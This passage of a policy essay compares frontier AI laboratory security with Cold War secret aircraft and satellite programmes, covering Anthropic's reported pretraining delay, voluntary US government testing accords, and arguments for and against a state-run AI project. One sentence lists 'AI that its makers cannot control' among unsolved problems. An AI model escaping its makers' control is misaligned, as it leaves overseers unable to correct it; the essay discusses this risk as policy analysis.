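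They write that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's latest work than the American government does, since American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. A former researcher told them that laboratories were trying to stop technical staff from talking to officials. If they are right, the laboratories have something odd in common with the U-2, whose purpose the Soviet government knew in the 1950s while most of Congress did not. But the President and the CIA decided who would know about the U-2, whereas the companies now decide who knows about their work.

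### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to alignment and other projects.

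Six weeks is between a tenth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models that Amodei describes. A company was therefore willing to give up part of its lead for security without a government order, which counts against Aschenbrenner's complaint that laboratories always put commercial interests first. This also surprised some observers, since a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

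The announcement also supports Aschenbrenner's warning that security takes years to build and that a laboratory starting late would have to choose between waiting for it and going ahead before it was ready. Amodei wrote that the next models needed a higher standard of security than Anthropic had at the time, so the company had been due to start training before its protection was ready.

Anthropic's delay in releasing its next AI model would have been harder to judge if it had been secret. Investors learned of it at once, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the shares rose. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. He argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. In 1961, nobody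 outside the government could have debated the A-12's schedule in this way.

### What Washington does for the laboratories

The CIA's Office of Security decided which Lockheed employees needed clearances and how to protect the factory. No American agency has that job at the AI laboratories, and the government has mostly offered voluntary cooperation.

- In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The *Washington Examiner*, in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), says that officials will see new models before release and look for national security risks. These tests protect the public from the models but do not protect the models from thieves.
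- In June a presidential order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. This could help the laboratories, but it is not a programme to guard them.
- On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". Open Magazine, in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, lists internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and reports that the White House may give the accord legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, confirms that it is voluntary.

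Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the administration says it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' classified work for the government is separate, and a laboratory can serve a military customer on a secure network while it trains its next model in a commercial data centre.

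Amodei wants legislation to require AI companies to host evaluators with access like an employee's, along with testing by the government or organisations it licenses. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators. The arrangement has a precedent in CORONA, where government representatives had permanent desks at the hidden plant where Lockheed assembled the payload. But those representatives worked for the customer and could change the contract.

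### The case for government-backed secrecy

Aschenbrenner argues that no private company can withstand an intelligence service that makes stealing its secrets a top priority. He cites a security expert's estimate that China could probably steal a model's weights even if a company did everything it could to protect them, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below ten per cent. He wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in secure rooms, intensive vetting, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He says only the government can vet staff that strictly, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the National Security Agency's experience.

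He answers the objection that this would slow research by arguing that the burden falls on the wrong party. A laboratory that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown loses ground to its competitors, so none wants to go first. If all of them accepted it, the United States would keep 90 per cent of its progress as a lead, instead of sharing all of it with China. A former OpenAI researcher, speaking more bluntly to Harris and Harris, guessed that the company's leaders knew about the danger but expected only light punishment for bad security, while they would lose their power and their chance at glory if they fell behind.

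The Cold War record supports this part of the argument. Lockheed did not have to weigh secrecy against keeping up with competitors, because the CIA had already chosen it and paid for the precautions. No AI laboratory has a customer that does this. The record also suggests that paying for security, or requiring it of every company, would remove much of the problem without making the research itself a government secret.

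Aschenbrenner's main historical example predates the Manhattan Project. In the autumn of 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and German scientists turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner calls Fermi's silence decisive, but it may have mattered less than he thinks, because historians also point to the German programme's low priority and small budget. Fermi also kept quiet at a colleague's request, when there was no government project to make him, so the example supports restraint in publishing better than it supports state control.

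Harris and Harris are more cautious about a national project than its other advocates. They spent a year studying how one might work or fail. Their list of unsolved problems includes Chinese components, researchers with ties to China, AI that its makers cannot control, and the danger of giving a small group unprecedented power. They recommend that the government start on security now, whether or not it launches a project.

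### The objections

The Cold War projects give mixed support to critics' claim that heavy security would slow research by keeping people apart. Johnson built the U-2 in a closed shop faster than Bell could finish a prototype in the ordinary way, partly because everyone inside could talk freely, but he had only a few dozen engineers in one building. Secrecy could cause delays when it extended to outsiders, as it probably did with the A-12's titanium supplier. A laboratory could probably isolate a team of dozens without slowing research much, but isolating thousands of employees would be more like the A-12 project.

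Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, because a small group would have to solve the safety problems without outside scientists and the public would have no say in decisions that affect everyone. The Cold War record supports him on this point. Keeping the U-2's photographs from Congress prolonged the argument over Soviet missiles, and the government told a series of lies about Powers's flight. Secrecy might have been easier to defend if only the pilots had been in danger, but a dangerous AI model could harm people who had never heard of it.

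Others think that secrecy would fail anyway. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record is imperfect, and his list of hostile states' successes includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the American government. Soviet intelligence infiltrated Los Alamos despite the Army's guards, and Boyce took papers out of a vault that operated under the CIA's rules. But no known spy gave away CORONA's camera or the A-12's design while they were in service. These cases suggest that governments can delay the loss of a design but cannot rule it out. A delay of several years was often enough for an aircraft, but a single theft of a model's weights gives the thief the whole model.

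Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a Manhattan Project for AGI would provoke China, which could sabotage it instead of accepting defeat. Schmidt had founded SCSP, which had recommended such a project to the incoming administration months earlier. The Cold War offers limited support for their warning. The Soviet Union shot down a U-2 as soon as it could, but it came to tolerate spy satellites after it had its own. It did not attack the factories that built the aircraft or the satellites, though neither technology threatened to leave it permanently behind.
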